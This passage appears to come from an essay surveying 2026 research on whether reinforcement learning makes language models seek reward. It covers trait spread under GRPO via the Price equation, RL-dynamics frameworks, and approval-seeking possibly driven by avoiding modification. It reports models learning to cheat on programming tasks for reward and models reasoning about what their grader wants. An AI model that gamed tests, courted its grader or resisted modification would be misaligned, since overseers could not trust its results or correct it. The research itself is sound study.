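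Motives other than reward would also fit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motives plausible, each aimed at something closely tied to success in training. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their measurement does not distinguish between the two, so self-preservation remains a possible motive.

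Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect, either. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained two models on programming tasks where cheating earned reward. Both learned to cheat on new kinds of task and sought reward more than before, but they showed essentially no bad behaviour on tests of character. A model can therefore acquire a narrow unintended goal without acquiring the other traits that people fear.

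Researchers have begun to explain these results with the mathematics of natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to GRPO, treating the answers a model might give as the population. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its answers, and these answers pass 60% of the time while the others pass 50% of the time. The covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Because this is positive, the trait spreads even though it is not directly rewarded. Once half the answers have the trait, the covariance is 0.025 and the trait spreads nearly three times as fast. In a small artificial case that the researchers could calculate exactly, the equation matched the rise and fall of traits very closely. They then tested it on small language models.

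Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model in which an AI could master every task with or without reasoning about the grader. The AI gets better at whichever approach it uses more, and habits carry over between environments, so an early lead for one approach can grow.

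This work uses an equation from evolutionary biology but doesn't infer a model's traits from those of animals. The "population" is one model's possible answers, so it contains no rivals, mates or kin, and researchers measure the covariance instead of guessing it from primate evolution. For reward-seeking, such measurements have largely replaced the analogy. They have not replaced it for dominance, which none of these studies measured, or for systems much more capable than the ones tested. Even the tests of current models have a weakness that Doomimir would recognize. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and sided with the user, in one case because the model reasoned that graders would reward this.
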